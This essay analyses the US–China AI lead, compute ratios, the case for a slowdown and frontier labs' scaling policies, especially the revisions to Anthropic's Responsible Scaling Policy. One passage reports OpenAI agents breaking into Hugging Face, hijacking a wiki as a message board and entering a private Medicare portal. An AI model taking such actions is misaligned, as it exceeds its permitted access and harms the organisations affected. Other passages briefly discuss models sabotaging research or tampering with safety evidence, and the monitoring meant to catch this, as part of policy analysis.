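Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one capabilities index. American developers built every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The gap can change quickly. In July 2025 a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3, about 100 days after OpenAI's o3 had passed that level. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December, seven and a half months after o3. But Epoch AI's margin of error for DeepSeek's score runs from 141 to 147, so by the same method the lag could be roughly five to ten months.

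Later estimates mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) made a similar comparison on 3 December, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before the comparison. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If a Chinese company has a better model whose weights it hasn't published, these figures overstate China's lag.

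Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives one of the lowest estimates of the gap, two to three months, down from 12–14 months.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models, on the US government's own tests | About 8 months |
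| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | The two countries' capabilities, as a judgement | 4 to 8 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public closed models | 3 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the gap is calculated. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to estimate the gap: count from the release of the American model that scored just above the Chinese one, count from the one that scored just below, or fit smooth curves to both countries' scores. Counting from the model above makes the gap too short, because American progress had already passed the Chinese model's score by the time that American model came out. Raschka counts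 this way, so 93 days is probably a little low.

The choice of test matters more. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368, a difference of 8%. On Artificial Analysis's main index, Kimi scores 47 and Fable 65, a difference of 28%. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an essay on why American models have pulled ahead again, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (祁, 2026) notes that Kimi ranks twelfth on the main index but ranked fourth on the previous version. In late October, Artificial Analysis added real software projects, research tasks and more private questions. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they are closer to the work people now want models to do. In April, Stanford's AI Index had put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7% (Caixin Global, 2026). Converting such percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores rise.

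CAISI's eight-month estimate has also drawn criticism. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* pointed out that only the US government can run some of the tests, and said they would not be surprised if Chinese testers reached the opposite conclusion.

Allowing for unreleased models, a US lead over China of four to eight months seems a reasonable assumption when deciding whether to slow down, and three months a cautious one.

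### Compute

The American advantage in compute is larger, but it also depends on what is compared. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of total capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at about 9 to 1. These figures come from different sources, so they don't prove that the gap has widened. According to Parrack, a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, because more American companies share the national total.

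The gap is widest between individual data centres. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

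Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings.

China can still build very good individual models. RAND points out that American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far less compute has enough for a few big training runs. It has less left for experiments and serving customers.

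### What each kind of lead allows

A lead measured in months limits how long the United States can move more slowly than China without falling behind. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers kept their present speed, a six-month lead would last six months.

The size of the United States' lead in compute determines how much research it can give up without moving more slowly than China. A company with three times its rival's compute could put two-thirds of its own to other uses and still run as many experiments as the rival. It could do this for years if it kept that advantage.

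The number of months by which the United States leads China therefore matters most for a full pause, while its advantage in compute matters most for a partial slowdown. Neither would make it safe for the United States to go more slowly than China for a long time.

### Forethought's case that the US can afford to slow down

Parrack wrote the essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very powerful AI. Parrack assumes that slowing down makes AI safer and examines only whether the United States would lose its lead by doing so. The slowdown in the essay is something like a compute cap, with companies still selling and using AI.

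Rushing also wastes time. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier company might have avoided some of this and finished no later. This argument is plausible for a mild slowdown, but it can't justify a severe one, because Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap to cause a year's delay, which is much longer than the time OpenAI lost.

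Next, slowing down gives companies time to improve security. A lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model.

The third step is about research speed. More compute allows a company to run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but doubling it doesn't double the rate of discovery. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is almost exactly a square root:

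$$\sqrt{3.5} \approx 1.87.$$

The American company could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety, then match its rival's speed with a fraction of its own compute. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as the rival, keep extending its lead, and use the rest for safety and security.

Finally, compute is useful for more than research. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies of them in its economy and armed forces. Parrack adds that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. That ratio, (9 − 0.5)/0.5, assumes a single American research effort. If three American companies each matched China's, the ratio would still be 15.

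By the same square-root rule, the American company could divide its research compute by 3.5, work at a little over half its present speed, and still match the Chinese company. If it cut its research compute by about 43%, it would still use twice as much as its rival and would work roughly a quarter more slowly than now. In Larsen and Dean's example, the 15% cap would cut research compute by a factor of 4.3, slightly more than the American advantage of 3.5. The American company would then do research about 9% more slowly than its rival, so a six-month lead would last about five years. These estimates assume that the rival makes progress only through its own research and devotes a similar share of its compute to it.

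Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI improves. Under Cotra's formula, 3.5 times the compute would make research 3.5 times as fast if AI models did all the labour on the same chips.

### Three ways it could go wrong

Parrack considers the objections that China might pool its compute when the United States can't, that export controls might fail, and that the United States might lose its lead by accident.

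The most serious problem for the figures above is that China could pool its compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute in one developer. It estimates that China has enough chips to match training runs that use about 100,000 chips, and possibly several times more, but not the millions that a frontier model might need by 2030.

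Suppose the leading Chinese developer has 20% of the country's AI compute. Its American counterpart, with 3.5 times as much, has the equivalent of 70% of China's total. To match a pooled Chinese project that used half of China's compute for research, the American company would have to devote over two-thirds of its compute to research, leaving little room to slow down. Parrack's reply that each American company could match such a project with a small fraction of its compute looks too optimistic, unless several Chinese companies divided the work. The United States as a whole would still have far more compute, but its companies would have to cooperate, or the government would have to make them. To pool its compute, China would also have to take it away from its other companies and their customers, which other countries would probably notice.

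The problem with export controls would take longer to matter. CEPA, a think tank, expects China to develop its own advanced chip industry eventually, and to reach advanced AI "probably within a handful of years". Even if China's stock of compute began growing twice as fast as America's, closing a gap of 9 to 1 would take about 3.2 years. A gap of 3.5 to 1 between companies would close in 1.8 years. This is therefore a weak objection to a one-year slowdown, but a strong objection to one that relies on the advantage in compute for most of a decade.

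The United States could lose its lead by accident if it misjudged China's progress. The AI Futures Project replies that American companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, but they would have to notice in time. Suppose a halt could last 12 months before China caught up, Chinese companies kept new models in-house for three months, and American companies needed two months to restart. The Americans would have to decide by month 10, when the newest Chinese models they could see would date from month 7. Spending twice as much on research as the rival leaves more room for this kind of mistake than spending the same amount, which is a good reason to prefer Parrack's milder version.

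### Enough for a year, or enough to be safe

The AI Futures Project agrees that the United States has room to slow down. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the Americans halted, and that the Americans could reduce the risk substantially by using that year well. But it thinks domestic measures can gain at most a year or so, whereas an international agreement could gain years or decades.

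A year is far less than Lifland thinks is needed. On Parrack's argument, a partial slowdown to half speed would stretch two years of work to four, adding two years if the advantage in compute lasted. That is more than a halt could gain, but probably still too little for Lifland. A partial slowdown would also let China set the pace of frontier development, since the United States would have to speed up whenever China did.

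Someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that an extra year or two would make a large difference can therefore support an American slowdown without a treaty, but anyone who shares Lifland's view of alignment needs China to slow down too.

### Whether a slower leader would slow its followers

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) says the question should be what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. It attributes part of Chinese capability to China's own compute, talent and data. The rest comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the help that American models give Chinese researchers.

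The AI Futures figures imply a rough size for the American part. If China would need 12 months to close a gap of four to eight months, its developers would be moving at between a third and two-thirds of their normal speed. Parrack's figures suggest much the same. If American research were 1.9 times as fast and nothing else mattered, the gap should have grown steadily, but Epoch AI found that it stayed between four and 14 months from 2023 to 2025. Something else must have kept Chinese companies close. Copying is an obvious candidate, but reproducing a result is also easier once somebody has shown that it's possible, and Chinese engineers may use their compute better.

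The dispute over copying became diplomatic in 2026. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

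Both positions can be partly right, because a standard technique can still give one company a great deal of another's work. In February Anthropic said that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Qi, the most valuable data shows how a strong model works through a long task, such as reading a codebase, finding a fault, running tests and correcting its own mistakes. A company with little compute would otherwise need many expensive attempts to produce such examples. But Qi notes that the Chinese companies haven't confirmed all the details, and that nobody can yet say how much distillation added to any one model.

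There are good reasons to doubt that it explains everything. CEPA notes that Liang, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly built its research team from people trained in China. DeepSeek also made real advances in efficiency, which Qi says American companies have since absorbed. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. *America First*, an essay on the response to Moonshot's Kimi K3, discusses researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what contributed to the model. The essay concludes that if the estimate is about right, slowing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere too, but it notes that Leech's confidence in the estimate is unclear.

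How much a slowdown affects followers also depends on its form. If an American company keeps its new models private, rivals can still distil the old ones. A compute cap that leaves more chips for customers keeps the current models on sale, so Chinese companies could copy them and close most of the gap before copying stopped being useful. The American lead would probably shrink before it held steady. A waiting period before a company may use its new model for research could help rivals even more, because they might distil the model after its release while its maker was still waiting.

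American companies began restricting access to the most useful outputs in 2026, and Kimi fell in the rankings soon afterwards. Artificial Analysis changed its tests at almost the same time, so the fall is not clear evidence that distillation mattered. A gap that widened on unchanged tests over the next few releases would be better evidence.

Theft could erase the lead much faster than distillation. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security start-up Hacktron got into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. If a start-up can do that, an intelligence agency presumably can too. A stolen model that could do AI research would give China the lead and the means to extend it, though China would still have less compute to run it on.

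Harjas argues that American companies shouldn't push the frontier until they can resist theft by a state. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing research while hurrying to improve security might leave the United States with a larger lead than racing would. This works only if security improves, because a company that merely slows down gives thieves more time to steal the same model.

### China's response

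China's government dismissed the American chief executives' calls for a slowdown in September as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, a TechRadar article (Collins, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interests.

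The Amodei essay that Guo was responding to proposed slowing down, but it also said that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China. In the remarks Collins quotes, Guo rejects the hostility but doesn't address whether frontier AI is moving too fast, so the remarks are weak evidence that China would refuse a reciprocal offer. President Trump had been no more encouraging. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead.

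The terms on offer will probably matter more than the September exchange. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to secure an agreement that binds both countries. Anthropic expects to have the best chance of engaging China on safety if the United States first tightens export controls, disrupts distillation and defends its advantage in compute. Pressure may give China a reason to negotiate, but if Salib is right, China would reject a deal that made the resulting American lead permanent.

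Qi describes how the situation may look to Chinese developers. American companies are closing off their models to outsiders while using them more and more to build the next generation. Qi fears that if both trends continue, the gap could change from a fairly stable number of months to a lasting difference in research speed, though there isn't yet enough evidence that this has happened. On this view, a limit on using AI for AI research would benefit China because it would restrain American companies most where they are furthest ahead. Qi also expects AI research to become fully automated eventually unless companies or governments deliberately restrain it.

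Some Chinese developers have made safety commitments. Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, along with the main American developers. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments through a Chinese industry alliance, covering matters such as safety testing and transparency. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk framework with red lines that developers should not cross.

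These documents make it hard to claim that Chinese developers don't recognise the danger, but they are much weaker evidence of what a company would do if one of its models proved dangerous. Moonshot and DeepSeek also publish the weights of their best models, so neither could withdraw a model if its dangers were discovered after release.

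## What company policies say would make them stop

American developers also have written policies that list the findings that are supposed to make them hold back. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks for their laws, but each company still writes its own and can rewrite it. Anthropic is on its ninth version, which promises much less than the first.

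### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level was a set of safeguards, mainly against misuse and theft, and more dangerous models needed higher levels. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could protect them (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). If the safeguards weren't ready, the company could choose which of the two to do, but it had to do at least one. As late as May 2025, the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

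Anthropic's policy always had an exception for rivals, though it was very narrow at first. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government to regulate.

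Anthropic also loosened some details. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that the security standard at that level did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that people seeking help with weapons would be more likely to get it through a jailbreak than by stealing a model. That may well be right, but Mowshowitz faults the policy for changing requirements when they became inconvenient.

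### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came out on 24 February 2026 without the promise to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that a careful company that stops only gives the lead to careless ones. Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that Washington had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. For instance, RAND says that meeting the toughest security standard in its report is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

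Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial might have resolved the question, but more powerful models were available by the time such a trial finished.

Anthropic made a similar change to its threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the company removed the threshold. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had already promised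 to write sabotage risk reports for its new frontier models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of that decision. The change therefore did more to remove the obligation than to end the analysis.

Williams and Freund also report that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would require it to stop. If it doesn't declare it, the company keeps going and outsiders get a misleading picture of the risk.

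The new version also changed what happens when nobody knows much about rivals. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. If it has no idea how careful its competitors are, the old rule would normally have left it with the strong safeguards, and the new rule leaves it with the weak ones. ("Weak" is relative: Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, and promised to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever anyone else did.)

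### The automated-research threshold

The most important threshold in the current policy concerns AI that does AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) put it at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers found this unclear, since it could refer either to progress or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic has since rewritten it twice. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, there are two ways to meet it:

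- **Replacement:** Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration:** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace it saw before AI helped much. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips, so that if the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate further.

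The allowance for cost makes sense because AI gets cheaper. If the cost of a given quality of AI falls by a factor of three to four each year, models that cost five times as much as people will cost the same as people in 14 to 18 months.

"Twice as fast" is easy to misread. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which training compute triples and methods become three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as 3 × 3, or 9, times the compute. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

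$$9 \times 9 = 81.$$

Because this kind of growth compounds, an 18-fold gain in a year is about 1.3 times as fast as a ninefold gain, not twice as fast.

The condition about automation also matters. Suppose Anthropic bought far more chips than usual, so that compute grew 27-fold while methods improved threefold. The combined gain would be 81-fold, but it would not meet the threshold because the extra progress would come from buying chips. If compute only tripled, methods would have to improve 27-fold to reach 81. That is three normal years of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3) in one year, and AI would be the obvious explanation.

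Version 3.4 settled a harder case. Suppose good ideas are running out, and progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate relative to what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this doesn't count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. That is reasonable for this threshold, but a company in this position would depend heavily on AI systems to do its research, and they could sabotage its work even if progress never sped up. Anthropic addresses that danger under a separate threshold, for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, where it promises to describe the models, its monitoring and the risk.

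### Anthropic has already met it

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus from the autumn of 2026, when the company was preparing to sell shares. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not on what it had observed from current ones.

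The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the other statement, which was about a trend rather than a single model.

In August Anthropic reported that the acceleration was less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR accepted that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the twofold threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. Most of the researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't quite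 crossed the threshold by then. Cotra concluded from METR's later findings that they had since crossed it.

A threshold that a company can meet by "expecting" something is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected, and it had METR leave out its forecasts. But a forecast is probably a better warning than the alternative, which is to wait for benchmark trends that show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done.

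The announcement also gives weak support to the argument about incentives. Anthropic declared the threshold early, based on a forecast, once doing so no longer meant stopping. But a company selling shares also has to tell investors about its risks, which may explain the early declaration.

### What meeting the threshold requires

Anthropic's policy doesn't require a halt. The company plans to run "moonshot" research projects on security, test its models' alignment systematically, and log all critical AI development so that AI can search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It wants its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug-bounty participants combined. It will report publicly on all this, with at least one independent outside reviewer. Some of these plans come from a published roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

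Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are far more demanding. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even spies from a leading state or its own insiders, including the chief executive, couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models have no dangerous goals, or at least are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, while allowing for the possibility that the models have tampered with the evidence. This is close to a safety case, and a developer that took it seriously might have to stop for a long time. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally.

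### When Anthropic would have to delay

Anthropic's only promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold, and depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic in the lead.** It has a highly capable model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
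| **Careful competitors.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed these competitors' overall safety, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it does |
| **A better safeguard elsewhere.** There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy for about the same cost or less | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

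Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model and needs six months to make a strong argument that it is safe. What it has to do depends on what it believes about its rivals:

| What Anthropic believes | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Rivals are clearly behind, by nine months | Delay development and deployment until the argument is ready or the lead is no longer significant |
| Rivals are close, and all can show that they have contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
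| Rivals are close, and nobody knows how careful they are | No delay |

When rivals are clearly behind, how long Anthropic would have to delay depends largely on the word "significant", which it doesn't define. If "significant" means more than three months and the argument takes six months to finish, a nine-month lead gives Anthropic just enough time to finish it. With a five-month lead, Anthropic would have to wait only two months, and could then go ahead with the argument four months short of completion. In both cases, it would burn only part of its lead, in Carlsmith's sense.

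When rivals are close and careful, the delay could be very short, and Anthropic doesn't have to wait at all if it is already as careful as they are.

Neither promise applies when rivals are close and nobody knows how careful they are. This is also the most likely of the three situations, because the evidence has to cover every close competitor, and doubt about one is enough to produce it. If there were three close competitors, and Anthropic had an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have evidence about all of them only about half the time. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that in many cases "we will not have enough information to determine that the relevant ...", and that it will have to use its best judgement.

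The appendix requires a company to delay only if it finds strong evidence about its rivals, so uncertainty about them counts in favour of going ahead. Under the break-even rule, it often shouldn't, because a rival whose level of care is unknown might well be no more dangerous than Anthropic. The appendix also replaces the old bad incentive with a new one, because the company has little reason to look for that evidence.

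The clause creates another problem if other companies copy it. Suppose two developers are equally advanced, neither can yet make a strong argument for safety, and each has promised to delay if the other can make one. Neither has to delay, although both might have been glad to wait if the other did. This is the stag hunt again, and the appendix doesn't give either side a way to go first.

Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It added this in version 3.1 of its policy, in April 2026, though it said it had always been free to do so. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has since paused the general release of its new advanced models. But any company is free to pause, and a promise to consider pausing gives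 outsiders very little idea of when it will happen.

It is also unclear whether the announcement of 10 November brought the appendix into force. The appendix applies to models, but the announcement was about the pace of progress, and Anthropic had just denied that Mythos 5.2 qualified. However, the promise about being in the lead also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", which could describe the future models in its forecast. Anthropic told investors only that it was still evaluating the implications.

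### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to do next. The officer also interprets the policy, so someone inside the company decides what words such as "soon" and "significant" mean. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, normally hear about the decision afterwards.

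They have a real say in one important case, when Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because rivals make its own contribution to the danger look small. Both must then approve the risk report. If the overall danger from the industry's models is high, Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic therefore at least has to make its argument about rivals in writing, and to people other than the chief executive.

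Other checks are weaker. Outsiders review compliance about once a year, but they look at whether Anthropic followed its procedures, and not at whether its decisions were right. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, which means that it could give no notice at all. (It hasn't used this freedom lately: the policy's web page, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December, still lists the July version as the latest.)

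### The other American developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have policies of the same general kind. Companies revise them often, so the table gives the date of each edition.

| Policy | Trigger | Required action | Who decides | Exception tied to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | "High" or "critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | High: no deployment without sufficient safeguards. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has worked out what they should be | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | May lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
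| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | No release until the company accepts a safety case; for AI research, this includes large internal deployments | Internal governance bodies | May make its adoption of the measures depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | A model that would substantially help, or uniquely enable, a catastrophic hacking or weapons scenario | High risk: no release. Critical risk: stop development | Senior managers | None as such, but help that is already available elsewhere isn't "unique" |
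| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | Test scores, such as answering 1 in 20 or more restricted questions about weapons | No deployment until the scores are acceptable | The company, with named staff responsible for particular risks | None as explicit as OpenAI's |

OpenAI and Meta went furthest in their written policies, since each named a level at which development itself should stop, but the level was high. One of OpenAI's tests for critical self-improvement was AI that produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept this up for several months, so OpenAI would have stopped late. Anthropic's threshold gives an earlier warning because it requires only a doubling of the pace, and a forecast is enough, but reaching it doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop.

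OpenAI's exception for rivals was also narrow. The company had to confirm rigorously that a rival had released such a system. It could then lower its own safeguards only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it publicly admitted doing so, and if it stayed more protective than the rival. Suppose again that rivals are close and nobody knows how careful they are. OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards because it couldn't confirm anything, while Anthropic would have no duty to delay. In this respect, OpenAI's 2025 text resembles the policy that Anthropic gave up. OpenAI seems to have become stricter since then. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said that tougher requirements were slowing its releases.

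Meta's wording favors Meta. A model "uniquely" enables an attack only if nothing else would enable it, so every dangerous model that a rival releases makes Meta's next one less likely to reach the critical level. Meta wouldn't have to invoke an exception or tell anyone that a rival had affected its decision.

### Honesty or a broken promise

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think the company had three options. It could keep its promise and stop, losing its place at the frontier. It could keep the promise and then use the exception for rivals, which would tempt it to claim that its own models added little risk. Or it could admit that it wouldn't stop and offer something else. They prefer the admission, provided the new risk reports and safety goals prove useful. The reports cover some models that only Anthropic's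 staff can use, and at the time no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to go ahead.

They have reservations, however. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more attention than one that publishes a report concluding that the risk is too high and then carries on. Other companies copied Anthropic's first policy, and they might also follow it in dropping the promise to pause without publishing the reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals and mostly assesses its own progress. One reason they worry less than others is that they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

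The critics mostly agree that the old policy had to be dropped. In remarks that Mowshowitz collected, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it unworkable and said Anthropic should never have published it. The critics object to how Anthropic benefited from the policy while it was in force. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. When a critic complained in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that they were very clear and accused him of not having read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change.

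Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. He would now treat everything in the policy as a statement of intent. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, sees a pattern in what Anthropic employees told him. He says that in 2022 they told him not to worry because Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that when this stopped being true, they pointed to the scaling policy.

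Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it by arguing that nobody knows enough about future AI to choose binding commitments wisely. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee who defends it, says the company misjudged what the political environment would be by now, and that the new promises still matter somewhat because outsiders can check more of them.

The texts support the critics on one point. In February, Anthropic deleted its promise instead of using the exception for rivals, which defenders often cite to show that the promise was always conditional. That exception had its own conditions, and Anthropic didn't say that any rival had met them. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the deletion was allowed, but a reader in 2024 could not have used the exception to predict when the promise would lapse. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments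 on intolerable risk, which Anthropic signed in 2024 and which made no exception for careless rivals.

The defenders have the stronger argument about what to do next. If Anthropic was never going to stop alone, its promise to stop gave regulators and the public false comfort, and it was better to admit this before a dangerous model existed than once one was finished. That doesn't excuse Anthropic for replacing the promise with so few firm ones. Williams and Freund suggest that it could guarantee a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability. It could do either without knowing anything about its rivals.

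Mowshowitz has also promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and seriously harms its own interests by doing so.

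## Whether a developer would really stop

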